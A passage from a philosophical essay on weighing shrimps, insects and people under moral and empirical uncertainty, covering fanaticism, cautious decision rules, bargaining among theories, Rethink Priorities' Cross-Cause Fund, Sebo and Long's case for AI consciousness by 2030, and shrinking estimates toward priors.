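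If every swap is an improvement and "better than" is transitive (if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C), the final gamble must be better than the certain good we started with, which is fanaticism. To avoid it, we have to refuse one of the swaps or give up transitivity. With a threshold of one in a million, we would refuse the 1,375th swap, turning down a thousandfold gain because the swap would reduce our chance by about one in a hundred million.

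Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) concludes that we should accept fanaticism because the alternatives are even less plausible. One problem Wilkinson raises is that rejecting fanaticism can make the choice between two acts depend on remote events that neither act could affect, such as how well people lived in ancient India.

Baker lists further objections to ignoring small probabilities. If we ignore them, we would treat a lottery that almost certainly pays a penny but carries a tiny risk of doom as a free penny. Some versions of the rule also allow a trader to lead us through a series of exchanges that leaves us with less than we started with.

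Even if we accept these drawbacks, the rule doesn't let us ignore shrimps. Someone who thinks there is a 5% or 10% chance that shrimps are sentient can't call that chance tiny, since the chance of tossing four heads in a row is about 6%. Barbara, the police officer at the shooting range, had a 10% chance of hitting a cleaner, and nobody would say she could ignore it. A threshold high enough to exclude shrimps at 10% would also allow her to shoot.

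A more modest threshold might not exclude nematodes. A threshold of 1% would exclude them on Rethink Priorities' median estimate but not on its mean. People who want to ignore nematodes on these grounds need to defend a lower probability as well as a threshold.

### Fear of the worst case

In *Prioritizing animals of uncertain sentience*, Clatterbuck looks for a rule that would favour humans without assuming that human experiences matter more. She considers a hypothetical choice between two projects of similar cost. One would help 100 million farmed shrimps, raising the value of each life from −0.01 to 0. The other would help 1,000 humans, raising the value of each life from 10 to 50. The humans are certainly sentient, while the shrimps have a 0.1 chance of being sentient.

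If the shrimps are sentient and we do nothing, their lives are worth −1,000,000 in total and the humans' lives are worth 10,000. If the shrimps are not sentient, only the humans' 10,000 counts. The table shows each option's total in both cases. The last column gives the result for someone who is averse to bad outcomes and squares the probability of the better case.

| Option | Shrimps are sentient (0.1) | Shrimps are not sentient (0.9) | Expected value | With the probability squared |
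|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −990,000 | 10,000 | −90,000 | −180,000 |
| Help shrimps | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Help humans | −950,000 | 50,000 | −50,000 | −140,000 |

To get the last column, we take the value of the worse case and add the improvement the better case would bring, multiplied by the square of the better case's probability. Helping the humans gives at least −950,000, with a 0.9 chance of a further 1,000,000, so the result is −950,000 + (0.9² × 1,000,000) = −140,000.

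Caution favours the shrimps here, even though the humans are certain to benefit, because in the worst case vast numbers of shrimps are suffering and nobody helps them. The cautious person reduces the weight on the shrimps not being sentient from 0.9 to 0.81, and so in effect treats the chance that they are sentient as 19% instead of 10%. This increases the shrimps' lead over the humans from 60,000 to 150,000. Like Birch's precautions, this rule responds to the possibility of suffering, but it also adds up the suffering and ranks the results.

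### Fear of achieving nothing

Someone can also be cautious about wasting her efforts. Clatterbuck imagines a philanthropist who moves millions of dollars from helping malnourished children to helping farmed insects that she thinks have a 1% chance of being sentient. The insects are so numerous that this maximises expected value. But there is a 99% chance that she is achieving nothing, and many people would call that a massive risk.

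To allow for this worry, we compare each option with doing nothing. Helping the shrimps has a 0.1 chance of adding 1,000,000 units of value, and helping the humans adds 40,000 for certain. Helping the shrimps has the larger expected gain, at 100,000. But if we square the probability of making a difference, that gain falls to 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000, and helping the humans ranks higher.

So the two kinds of caution give opposite advice. They also have different break-even probabilities of sentience. With Clatterbuck's numbers, someone who maximises expected value should help the shrimps if their chance of being sentient is above 4%. The threshold is about 2% for someone who fears the worst case and 20% for someone who fears achieving nothing.

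Clatterbuck chose 10% as a low estimate of the probability that shrimps are sentient. Rethink Priorities' mean estimate is about 43%, and at that probability even the person who fears achieving nothing should help the shrimps. Squaring 0.426 gives about 0.18, so helping the shrimps scores roughly 180,000, compared with 40,000 for helping humans. This rule therefore favours humans only if we also think shrimps are fairly unlikely to be sentient.

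Clatterbuck thinks that fear of achieving nothing is a better reason to favour humans than the hierarchical view, because it doesn't require anyone to say that equal pains matter unequally. It also depends on evidence, so if new experiments convinced us that shrimps feel pain, the penalty on helping them would disappear. Someone with a hierarchical view could accept the same experiments and still discount the pain.

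Hilary Greaves and others have objected that this attitude is self-centred. A person who cares about the world should want shrimps to suffer less, whether or not she is the one who made the difference. Clatterbuck replies that the attitude needn't be about oneself. If there are 1,000 ways the future could go, we might prefer an act that improves most of them a little to one that improves a single future enormously, no matter who performs the act. This makes the attitude less self-centred, but anyone who holds it still has to explain why the number of improved futures should matter in addition to how much better they are.

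The rule can also favour small animals if we help several kinds at once. Suppose a donor divides his money among shrimps, honeybees, black soldier flies, mealworms and silkworms, and thinks each has a 10% chance of being sentient. Clatterbuck puts the donor's chance of helping at least one sentient species at 50%, but the correct figure is 41% if the chances are independent. If either all these animals are sentient or none are, it is 10%. Whether he should spread his money therefore depends partly on whether sentience evolved once or several times.

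### Avoiding unknown odds

Matt has seen a coin tossed 1,000 times, and it came up heads about half the time. Pat knows nothing about the coin. Both give heads a probability of 0.5, but Pat might sensibly be less willing to bet on it. Given a choice between a certain $1 and a bet that wins $10 on heads and loses $5 on tails, Matt may take the bet, which is worth $2.50 on average, while Pat takes the dollar.

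Our probabilities for shrimps and insects are more like Pat's than Matt's. Clatterbuck points out that someone who avoids unknown odds could help humans or pay for research into which animals are sentient. Karnofsky has argued for this kind of caution because ordinary expected value calculations favor projects we know little about. The less we know about such projects, the more room there is for very large possible benefits, which raise their expected value.

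This is a good reason not to trust the larger estimates for nematodes. But it also means an animal can lose out because scientists have neglected it, as they have neglected farmed shrimps. If the rule has us choose humans because we know too little about shrimps, and we never pay for the research, we will keep choosing humans whatever shrimps feel.

### Why chickens do well

Clatterbuck adds a third project, which would help a million chickens by raising the value of each life from −1 to 1. She gives chickens a 0.9 chance of being sentient, and assumes that if shrimps are sentient, chickens are too.

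| Option | Expected value | If we fear the worst case | If we fear achieving nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −990,000 | −1,170,000 | 0 |
| Help shrimps | −890,000 | −980,000 | 10,000 |
| Help chickens | 810,000 | 650,000 | 1,620,000 |
| Help humans | −950,000 | −1,130,000 | 40,000 |

Two of these figures differ from Clatterbuck's tables, which mistakenly give −1,279,900 for doing nothing and 810,000 for chickens in the last column. The corrections don't change the ranking. Chickens rank first under all three rules because they are numerous and very likely to be sentient, so squaring 0.9 lowers their score only slightly.

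Caution about unlikely minds therefore generally moves the priority from shrimps to chickens rather than to humans. Many people would find that result almost as hard to accept. To put humans ahead of chickens, we would need to dispute the weights instead. Under the rule most favourable to humans, they would come first if each chicken gained less than about a fortieth of what Clatterbuck supposes.

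### Whether many small benefits can outweigh a large one

Alonso objected to the nematode calculation because a long period of mild pain doesn't add up to a short period of agony. This is a form of limited aggregation, on which we may add up benefits to different individuals only if each is large enough compared with the competing benefit. Most people would save one person's life rather than cure any number of mild headaches, but they would prevent enough cases of lifelong paralysis rather than save one life. The usual explanation is that a headache, unlike paralysis, is tiny compared with the loss of a life.

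In *The Moral Importance of Low-Welfare Species*, Lohmar (2025) considers whether this reasoning gives people priority over small animals. If the most we could do for a bee is tiny compared with saving a person's life, then no number of bees could outweigh one person. The argument would work even if we were certain that bees are sentient.

Lohmar applies it to species whose lifetime welfare range is several orders of magnitude smaller than ours. Shrimps probably qualify even on Rethink Priorities' estimates, because their lives are so short. If a shrimp lives for six months and has 3.1% of our range at any moment, its lifetime range is about 0.02% of the lifetime range of a person who lives for 80 years.

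Lohmar nevertheless rejects the argument, because it could also be used against us. If there were beings whose lives could contain a million times as much welfare as ours, the argument would give priority to saving one of them over any number of humans, since each human life would be tiny in comparison. It would do so even if we could save a billion people instead, which would do a thousand times as much good in total. Few of us would agree that our lives were irrelevant. We could say that human lives are above some fixed threshold and bees' lives are below it, but the imagined beings would presumably set the threshold above us.

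Lohmar adds two arguments in favour of small animals. The first is about fairness. We can nearly always use our money to save human lives, so if no number of animals could outweigh a person, we should never spend anything on animals, however much good it would do. Perhaps we shouldn't even take a minute to let a bee out of the window, because many minutes like that would add up to enough time to help somebody. The second is about empathy. A bee's life is all the bee has, even if it may look insignificant to us.

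Lohmar tentatively proposes that a benefit is relevant if it is large enough in absolute terms or large enough relative to what the individual could ever enjoy. Saving a bee's life passes the relative test, so saving enough bees could outweigh saving a person. Sparing someone a headache fails both tests when a human life is at stake, so no number of headaches could outweigh that life. The absolute test is necessary because without it we would have to save one bee rather than spare all of humanity a headache.

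However, this proposal seems to conflict with transitivity. Suppose, as Lohmar does, that curing a headache and saving a bee's life are equally large benefits. Enough headaches can outweigh each bee's life, and enough bees' lives can outweigh a person's life. We would expect enough headaches to outweigh a person's life, but under the proposal no number can. A defender could reply that a benefit's relevance depends on what it competes with, but then our choice between two options may change when a third becomes available.

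Under Lohmar's principle, the donor with £20 might still be able to put children first. Stunning spares a shrimp a few bad minutes, which may be a small part of the welfare its life could contain. If so, the benefit could fail both tests when compared with a child's life, however many shrimps the donor helped. A reform that improved shrimps' whole lives would be harder to dismiss.

### Moral parliaments

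We could also decide by bargaining between our moral views instead of using a single score, as Tomasik prefers. In a moral parliament, each theory has delegates in proportion to our credence in it, and the delegates bargain over what to do. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Cotton-Barratt and Greaves, 2023) treats a person's decision as a negotiation between parts of her that are committed to different theories.

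A simple version shows how this limits the influence of extreme views. Suppose a donor has a credence of 0.6 in putting people first and 0.4 in putting shrimps first. Each view values every pound spent on its own cause equally, and if they can't agree, she gives nothing. Nash bargaining, named after the mathematician John Nash, multiplies the two views' gains together, with each gain raised to the power of her credence in the view. If *x* is the share of her money that goes to people, she should choose the *x* that maximises:

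*x*<sup>0.6</sup> × (1 − *x*)<sup>0.4</sup>

The answer is *x* = 0.6, so £12 of her £20 goes to bed nets and £8 to shrimps. Now suppose that, on the second view, shrimps matter a thousand times more than she had thought. Every gain on that view is a thousand times larger, but this multiplies the whole expression by the same factor for every *x*, so the best split is still 60 to 40.

This simple negotiation has the same drawback of ignoring the stakes. Dudeism would get as much of her money as Singer's view if she had equal credence in each. A real parliament could do better by trading across issues. Delegates for a view that gives great weight to farming and little to hospitals could concede on hospitals to get their way on farming. But Cotton-Barratt and Greaves conclude that the Nash bargaining approach is not completely immune to fanaticism.

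Many philanthropists divide their money among causes in proportion to their credence in the theories that recommend them. According to *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025), philanthropists distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way, although no earlier account of moral uncertainty supports it. The paper develops a form of bargaining that supports the practice.

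Dividing the money ensures that a view with 1% of our credence can't determine how the whole budget is spent. It doesn't tell us which view is right, and someone who maximises expected value would have no reason to divide the money if every pound did equal good. This protection again applies only to moral doubt. If the donor is certain of utilitarianism and unsure only whether shrimps feel pain, she has no rival moral views to divide the money between, unless she also doubts how to deal with risk.

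### Dividing a real budget

In May 2026, Rethink Priorities launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which puts several of these ideas into practice. It pools donations and divides them among funds for global health, animal welfare and the prevention of global catastrophes. Rethink Priorities argues that giving everything to one cause would require extreme confidence about moral weights, the effects of our actions and attitudes to risk.

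Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* describes the fund's model:

1. Researchers estimate how much good each recipient fund does per dollar, in units such as years of chicken suffering prevented.
2. They define a set of worldviews. Each combines moral weights with an attitude to risk and other assumptions, and has a credence.
3. They score every recipient fund under every worldview.
4. Six different methods, including Nash bargaining and expected choiceworthiness, each turn the scores into a division of the money. The final division is an average of the six, weighted by the researchers' credence in each method.

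The model handles an animal's chance of having moral status separately from its weight. A chicken with a 50% chance of feeling as much as a human has the same expected value as one that certainly feels half as much. But someone who fears achieving nothing should value the first chicken less. If she squares the probability, the first counts for 0.25 and the second for 0.5. The Moral Weight Project's 2023 figures combine probability and weight, so they can't be used to distinguish these cases.

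Averaging the methods also limits fanaticism. Suppose expected choiceworthiness had 20% of the credence. An extreme worldview could then take all of that fifth of the budget, but its share of the rest would depend on the other methods.

The fund has given out more than $700,000 in its first round, according to Nenadov Webster in *Cross-Cause Fund*. Animal welfare gets a large share, which was 46% at launch according to one commenter. Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* gives three reasons why animal welfare doesn't get everything: some worldviews give great weight to future people, animals may matter far less than we think, and animal charities run out of excellent uses for money sooner than health charities do. The last reason doesn't depend on moral uncertainty, so even a convinced utilitarian might divide a large enough budget.

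The results are still sensitive to the numbers that people dispute most. Rethink Priorities says that small changes in the moral weights of invertebrates can substantially change the share for animals. Grilo criticised the Donor Compass, a public quiz based on the same model, because its lowest nonzero weight for shrimps is 0.1% of a human's. He thinks the figure should be about a thousand times lower if weight is proportional to the number of neurons. Marcus Davis of Rethink Priorities replied that the quiz is a simplification and that an advanced version lets people enter their own weights.

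The choice of aggregation method also matters. Rethink Priorities' *We should be more uncertain about cause prioritization* warns that the evidence for using any particular method is weak, and that small changes to the list of projects can radically change the results.

The model also leaves out side effects on soil animals. In the comments on Rethink Priorities' launch announcement, Duffy explained that nobody yet has a framework for counting such effects consistently across all projects. Grilo objected that the model does include effects more than 500 years from now, which are also very uncertain. He also quoted St. Jules's point that if we give possible harms more weight than possible benefits and count wild invertebrates, most projects for larger animals will look worse than doing nothing. A donor who adopts a cautious rule to avoid wasting money on shrimps could therefore also have a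 reason not to help chickens.

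## How error builds up along a chain of doubtful premises

An argument can be probably unsound even when each of its premises is plausible. If it has five independent premises, each with an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 33%.

Errors in quantities build up in a similar way. Suppose we estimate how much good a charity does by multiplying five figures, each of which is typically too high or too low by a factor of three. If the errors are independent, some of them cancel, and the answer is typically wrong by a factor of about 12. If they all go in the same direction, it is wrong by a factor of 3<sup>5</sup>, or 243. Laing worried that errors in the Moral Weight Project went in the same direction, since all four choices he listed raised the numbers for animals.

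Sebo treats four views as live possibilities: that insects and AI systems matter morally, that all beings who matter have an equal stake in life, that the value of separate lives adds up, and that equal interests count equally across species and centuries. Together, these views seem to imply that we should steer a runaway trolley into a stranger to save two ants. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong raise the problem of conjunction, which is that each view can be a live possibility even if the combination is not.

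Suppose each view has an independent 30% chance of being true. The chance that all four are true is then about 0.8%. If an ant counts as much as a person in that case and for nothing otherwise, two ants have an expected weight of 0.016 of a person, and we should save the stranger. But a colony of ten million ants has the expected weight of 81,000 people. Pointing out that all four views must be true is therefore a poor defence against an argument from expected value, because large enough numbers can make up for a low probability. Someone who wants to save the stranger from the colony has to reject the calculation on other grounds. Weatherson, for example, would leave doubts about the moral views out of it.

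### When multiplying misleads

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky warns against the opposite mistake of dividing an event into so many stages that it looks almost impossible. Before the 2016 US election, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six things that had to happen for Donald Trump to win the Republican nomination. At even odds for each, Trump's chance would have been under 2%, but he won the nomination. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that prediction markets later put his chance at 75%, which implied roughly an 80% chance of getting enough delegates and a 90% chance of then getting through the convention. If we never give a stage a probability that high, we can make any event look unlikely by listing more stages.

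One of Yudkowsky's examples was the blogger jefftk's estimate of whether cryonics would work. The blogger's reply, *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, accepts that people can misuse the method and describes Yudkowsky's worry that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to add stages.

Multiplying probabilities also misleads when the premises are correlated. Suppose a plan works only if five kinds of farmed insect all feel pain, and each has an 80% chance of feeling pain. The plan has a 33% chance of working if the chances are independent, but an 80% chance if either all these insects feel pain or none do.

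There may also be several routes to the same conclusion. A shrimp might have moral standing because it can suffer, because it pursues goals or simply because it is alive. If each of these had an independent 20% chance of being correct and sufficient, the shrimp would have a 49% chance of having standing. An advocate can abuse this reasoning too, by listing more routes to make a conclusion look likely. Ten independent routes at 10% each give a 65% chance that at least one succeeds.

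### Conscious AI systems by 2030

Jeff Sebo and Robert Long argue that we should give some moral consideration to any being with at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of being conscious, and that some AI systems will have at least that chance by 2030. Sebo defended the first premise to 80,000 Hours by analogy with drunk driving, which is wrong even if it has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing someone.

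For the second premise, Sebo and Long list conditions that various theories treat as necessary for consciousness. They calculate the chance that each condition is a barrier by multiplying the probability that it is necessary by the probability that no AI system will meet it by 2030. They deliberately use figures more sceptical than their own views.

| Condition | Necessary | Unmet by 2030 | Barrier |
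|---|---|---|---|
| Biological material or function | 80% | 100% | 80% |
| A physical or virtual body | 70% | 10% | 7% |
| Perception of an environment | 70% | 10% | 7% |
| Self-awareness | 70% | 70% | 49% |
| Agency | 70% | 70% | 49% |
| A global workspace | 70% | 70% | 49% |
| Representation of its own mental states | 70% | 70% | 49% |
| Feedback loops in processing | 70% | 80% | 56% |
| A model of its own attention | 50% | 75% | 37.5% |
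| Anything the list leaves out | 75% | 90% | 67.5% |

To find the chance that nothing is a barrier, they subtract each figure in the last column from 100% and multiply the results:

0.2 × 0.93<sup>2</sup> × 0.51<sup>4</sup> × 0.44 × 0.625 × 0.325 ≈ 0.00105

This is just above one in a thousand. Sebo's own estimate is between one in 100 and one in 50, and he thinks being 80% confident that consciousness requires biological material would be close to hubris.

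A slightly more sceptical person can still avoid the conclusion, because raising the 80% to 81% lowers the product to 0.00099, which is below the threshold. Sebo and Long offer the table only to illustrate how sceptical we can be and still reach one in a thousand, which is why the product falls almost exactly there. The table therefore can't persuade anyone who finds its figures too generous.

The assumption of independence matters much more. Sebo and Long think that meeting one condition probably makes a system more likely to meet others, which would raise the chance of avoiding every barrier. The figures in the table are compatible with any chance from 0 to 20%, depending on how much the barriers overlap. The chance would be zero if they overlapped as little as possible and 20% if they overlapped as much as possible, because then only the biological barrier would limit it.

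The table also leaves out the step from consciousness to sentience. A system could be conscious without being sentient if none of its experiences felt good or bad. Sebo and Long expect this last step to be much easier than becoming conscious, but they assume this without argument. If a conscious AI system had only an even chance of being sentient, the product would fall to about one in 2,000.

However, the table leaves out theories that set a very low bar for consciousness, such as the view that processing information is enough. Sebo and Long think there is at least a one-in-a-thousand chance that some such theory is true and that AI systems meet its condition. That chance alone would meet their threshold.

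Sebo says they chose the threshold "semi-arbitrarily", partly to make the argument acceptable to sceptics. His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, asked whether it might be too easy to reach. He replied that it is too strict, because we should consider even a one-in-100,000 chance that an experiment would destroy the planet. Philosophers who think we may ignore small risks generally set the limit between one in 10,000 and one in 10 quadrillion.

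This is a good reply because the conclusion is modest. As a first step, Sebo suggests more research and the kind of ethical oversight we already have for animal experiments. Even a being that passes the threshold may not affect a particular decision. If a system has a one-in-40 chance of mattering, and an action has a one-in-40 chance of harming it if it does, the risk is one in 1,600, which is low enough to ignore under Sebo and Long's threshold. To conclude that AI systems take priority over people, we would also need to know how much they could feel, what would be good for them and whether small chances of welfare add up across enormous numbers of them.

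### Averages that depend on the weights

Another approach averages over theories of consciousness instead of multiplying the probabilities of separate conditions. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, sort the theories by whether they locate what matters for consciousness in behaviour, computation, the physical pattern of causes inside a system, the organisation of a living body, or the relation between a body and its environment. They estimate how likely a system is to be conscious on each view, then average these estimates, weighting each by their credence in that view.

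For current language models, the average ranges from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on how they read the evidence and distribute their credence. They stress that this range only shows how sensitive the calculation is to its assumptions.

The weights given to different views can settle the answer. Suppose an AI system has a 0.9 chance of being conscious if behaviour is what matters, and a 0.001 chance if a living body is. Someone with equal credence in the two views gets an average of 0.45, while someone with 1% credence in the first gets 0.01. If we have no evidence that favours one set of credences over the other, the average mostly reflects which credences we chose. The weight of the equality model in *Weighing Animal Welfare* had a similar effect on the welfare ranges of the simplest animals.

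The weights matter less when the theories agree. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) describes another model that combines many theories. The model's results strongly favour consciousness in chickens and very strongly favour it in humans. Most people would accept the result for humans without seeing the weights.

### Shrinking an estimate towards a prior

A restaurant with three reviews averaging five stars is probably not better than one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Holden Karnofsky uses this example in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) to argue that we should trust an estimate less when it rests on less evidence. A website that ranks beers adjusts for this by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer at the site's average of 3.66. If we did the same for the restaurants, the first would score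 3.97 and the second 4.70.

The imaginary reviews represent a prior, which is what we would expect before seeing the estimate. For charities, Karnofsky proposes averaging the prior and the estimate, with each weighted by the inverse of its variance. The variance is the square of the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the possible values are spread. If the prior has mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, and the estimate is *x* with an error whose standard deviation is *e*, then:

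adjusted value = (*m*/*s*<sup>2</sup> + *x*/*e*<sup>2</sup>) ÷ (1/*s*<sup>2</sup> + 1/*e*<sup>2</sup>)

This formula holds if both the prior and the error follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve.

Suppose a pound spent on bed nets does 1 unit of good, and before doing any calculations we expect a pound spent on some animal charity to do about as much. We then estimate that a pound spent on the animal charity does 1,000 units, with a standard deviation of 1,000. How far we should move from 1 towards 1,000 depends on how confident we were in our initial expectation.

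| Standard deviation of the prior | Adjusted value |
|---|---|
| 1 | About 1 |
| 100 | About 11 |
| 1,000 | About 500 |

Dividing every rough estimate by ten to be safe doesn't give the same result, because the estimate in the top row should shrink by a factor of 1,000 and the one in the bottom row should only halve. Grilo used a fixed discount like this to test Laing's objections, cutting all the project's welfare ranges by the same factor. Without a prior for shrimp charities, we can't tell whether that discount was large enough.

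We can also use the formula to answer Pascal's mugger. Suppose our prior for the value of an action has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the mugger's offer seems to be worth *X*, with an error as large as *X*. The adjusted value is *X*/(*X*<sup>2</sup> + 1), so once *X* is above 1, the offer is worth less the more he promises. An offer of 10 is worth about 0.1, and an offer of 1,000 about 0.001.

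The philosopher Toby Ord agreed in a comment that we should adjust estimates towards a prior, but objected that normal distributions are wrong for cases like the mugger's. A normal distribution makes extreme values almost impossible. If an outcome ten times as large is instead always a tenth as likely, the mugger's larger promises have the same expected value as his smaller ones, because the gain in size makes up for the lower probability. Karnofsky's answer to the mugger therefore depends on what we assume about outcomes far more extreme than any we have seen.

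Ord also pointed out that this argument is about how to calculate expected value, not whether to maximise it, so even a convinced utilitarian should accept it.

### Whether an uncertain prior should move a lot

Joey Savoie, who runs the charity incubator Ambitious Impact, cited Karnofsky's essay to explain why he didn't act on Grilo's figures for soil animals. Grilo replied that we should update less on uncertain evidence, but more when our prior is uncertain. He thinks any reasonable prior about soil animals is very uncertain, and suspects that his critics are relying on a prior about effects on people.

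The bottom row of the table supports his point about the arithmetic. Karnofsky rejects the general claim that we have only weak priors, because everyone has some experience of what actions accomplish. This experience is a good reason to doubt extravagant claims about how well a charity will run its programme. But we learn little from helping people about whether farmland is good for worms, so a wide prior seems right in this case.

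However, a wide prior leaves us very unsure. If the prior has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1,000, we start out with almost a 50% chance that the charity does harm. After adjustment, the expected value is 500, but there is still a 24% chance of harm.

We must also use the full error in the estimate when applying the formula. Grilo put the chance that nematodes have bad lives at 58.7%. If his uncertainty follows a normal distribution, its standard deviation is about 4.5 times as large as his central estimate. An estimate of 1,000 with an error of 4,500 shrinks to about 48, even with the widest prior in the table. Someone who maximises expected value should still act on an estimate of 48, so Grilo is right that we can't round such effects down to nothing. But the estimate is positive mainly because of a weak guess about whether the effect is good or bad.

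### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Suppose ten charities each do exactly 100 units of good per pound, but our estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 50. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 177 on average. None of the estimates is biased, but if we choose the charity with the highest estimate, we choose the one with the largest upward error. This effect is called the optimiser's curse, and it means that the option that looks best is probably one we have overestimated.

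The curse is worse when we know less about some options than about others. Suppose our estimates for five of the charities have an error of 10, and our estimates for the other five have an error of 1,000. The charity with the highest estimate will come from the poorly understood group about 97% of the time, and on average its estimate will be more than ten times too high.

Our estimates of how much good it does to help insects and worms are much less certain than our estimates for malaria charities. So when we compare ways of doing good, we should expect helping the smallest animals to have the highest estimate quite often, even if it is no better than the alternatives. It may still be the right choice. When the real differences between options are large compared with the errors, the option with the highest estimate may well be the best one, though we should still expect it to do less good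 than we calculated.

Coverage Critic (2019) notes that people can suffer from the optimiser's curse without calculating anything, because informally comparing opportunities and picking the most promising is also a kind of optimisation. The usual remedy is to shrink each estimate towards a prior, shrinking the roughest estimates most. Coverage Critic doubts that this solves the problem. The remedy also requires us to know how rough each estimate is, and for a shrimp's welfare range people disagree about that as much as about the estimate.

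### Effects that might be good or bad

Shrinking an estimate towards a prior with a mean of zero makes the estimate smaller but never changes its sign, and an enormous estimate can still be large afterwards. In Grilo's calculation, soil animals gained about 90,000 times as much as people, so the error in the estimate for soil animals would have to be about 300 times as wide as the prior before the benefit to people exceeded the shrunken estimate.

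We are clueless about an act if its largest effects might be good or bad and we can't say which is more likely. Some cluelessness seems harmless. If you stop to let a stranger cross the road, you may change whom she meets and which children are born, but you have no more reason to expect a dictator than a great doctor. It seems reasonable to let these possibilities cancel out.

With bed nets and soil animals, there are specific reasons on each side, and they don't obviously balance. More people need more farmland, but farmland might have fewer or more nematodes, and their lives might be bad or good. Like Pat with the unknown coin, a donor may have no idea which effect is more likely and still not believe that the odds are exactly even.

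Suppose she knows only that the chance that nets help soil animals is between 30% and 70%, and that the effect on those animals, good or bad, is 1,000 times as large as the benefit to a child. The expected effect on the animals is then between −400 and +400 times the child's benefit. She could be sure that the child's benefit outweighed it only if she knew that the chance was between 49.95% and 50.05%.

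She could act on her best guess, but a small piece of news might reverse her decision. She could pay for research instead, though it might not produce an answer for decades. Or she could set aside the effects she is clueless about and act on the rest, which means buying the nets. Most people do this without thinking about it, but it is hard to justify because she would be ignoring what may be by far the largest effect of her donation.

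### One long argument or many separate ones

Karnofsky gives more weight to a conclusion when several lines of analysis support it, especially if they are largely independent. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* develops this into what Karnofsky calls cluster thinking, in which we weigh several perspectives and limit how much any one can influence our decision. Under this approach, the less certain we are of the reasoning behind an action, the more hesitant we should be to take it.

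The formula for shrinking estimates explains part of the appeal. If the prior has a standard deviation of 100, one estimate of 1,000 with an error of 1,000 gives an adjusted value of 11. The adjusted value rises to 92 if ten such independent estimates average 1,000, and to 500 if a hundred do.

But suppose all the estimates share an assumption, such as hedonism, that accounts for half the variance in each one's error. Ten estimates then give an adjusted value of only 19. More estimates can't raise it above 21, because any error in the shared assumption affects them all. A donor who reads ten calculations in favour of shrimps, all based on the Moral Weight Project's welfare ranges, may therefore have little more evidence than if she had read one.

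Losing one of several separate considerations also does less damage to a case than losing a step in a single argument. The case for pain in crabs draws on their anatomy, the way they tend their wounds and their responses to painkillers. If wound-tending turned out to be a simple reflex, the case would be weaker, but the other evidence would remain. The argument for putting insects first depends on the claim that suffering adds up across individuals. If that claim is false, the argument fails, even with more evidence about insects' nerves.

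### What a bold conclusion would need

The claim that a donor should prioritize shrimp stunners over bed nets is better supported than any claim about nematodes, because we have some reason to think that stunning shrimps reduces their suffering.

It would also have to hold for any reasonable way of weighting the models of a shrimp's welfare range, and it doesn't. Grilo's figures favour the health charities if the exponent for the number of neurons is even slightly above 1. The donor would need evidence against the higher exponents, preferably from research that doesn't start from the same list of behaviours. She would then have to shrink the estimate towards a prior she could defend to someone who didn't already favour shrimps. Finally, she would need a reason to believe that many brief sufferings can outweigh a child's death, or an argument for stunners that doesn't depend on that claim.

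A law that requires farms to stun shrimps depends on much weaker premises. If stunning is cheap, the law can be worthwhile even if shrimps probably feel very little.

Confidence that shrimps hardly matter has to meet the same standard. Suppose a donor chooses bed nets because she is sure that a shrimp's suffering is less than a millionth as important as a person's. She is also relying on a particular exponent, and she has no better evidence for it than a donor who favours shrimps has for theirs.

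## What an intuition is worth against an argument

Most people who would buy the bed nets have no view about exponents. It seems obvious to them that eight children matter more than tens of thousands of shrimps, and that nobody should steer a trolley into a neighbour to save an ant colony. Judgements like these, which seem true without any supporting argument, are called intuitions. Philosophers disagree about how much an intuition should count against an argument when the person who has it can't say which step of the argument is wrong.

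### Why what seems true might be evidence

In *Compassionate Phenomenal Conservatism* (2007), the philosopher Michael Huemer defends the principle that if something seems true to you, you have at least some justification for believing it, unless you also have grounds for doubt. The principle covers the senses, memory, awareness of your own mind, and intuition. You may believe there is a cat on the couch because you seem to see one, and you may believe that nothing is completely blue and completely red at once because that seems true when you think about it.

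Seeming true is different from being believed. A straight stick looks bent in water even to someone who knows it is straight. People may also be inclined to believe they will go to heaven just because they want to, but Huemer's principle doesn't support such wishful thinking.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Conservatism* distinguishes two kinds of grounds for doubt. A rebutting defeater is evidence that what seems true is false, as when a stick in water looks bent but you feel it and find that it is straight. An undercutting defeater is evidence that the appearance is a poor guide, as when you learn that a red-looking object is under a red light. The object may still be red, but you can't tell by looking. The argument for putting insects first, if its premises are good, is a rebutting defeater for the intuition that people come first. Evidence that we would have this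 intuition whatever insects felt would be an undercutting defeater.

Huemer's main argument is that anyone who rejects the principle undermines their own position. We form nearly all our beliefs, including philosophical ones, on the basis of how things seem. If seeming true gave us no justification, the critic would have none for rejecting the principle. Some critics reply that only certain appearances count. Laurence BonJour, for example, thinks an intuition counts only if it follows reasonably careful thought. Huemer answers that we already have grounds to doubt careless judgements, because we know carelessness leads to mistakes.

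The principle also seems to give some justification to people with terrible views. If the slave trade seemed acceptable to John Newton while he captained slave ships, he had some justification for thinking so until he had grounds for doubt. A defender can reply that he had plenty of grounds, since he profited from the trade and saw its cruelty. But this reply also weakens the case against the argument for insects, because the people who find its conclusion absurd are humans, and humans would lose out if it were accepted.

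### Running the argument backwards

Some sceptics argue that nobody can know that physical objects exist. G. E. Moore answered that he knew the pencil in front of him existed, and that he was surer of this than of the sceptics' premises. He concluded that at least one of those premises was false. Most philosophers who study knowledge find the sceptics' conclusion implausible or even absurd, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, although they have never agreed on a refutation. So it can't always be irrational to reject an argument before finding the mistake in it.

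We can treat the argument for insects in the same way, because any valid argument also works in reverse:

- If the premises are all true, insects come before people. The premises are all true. So insects come before people.
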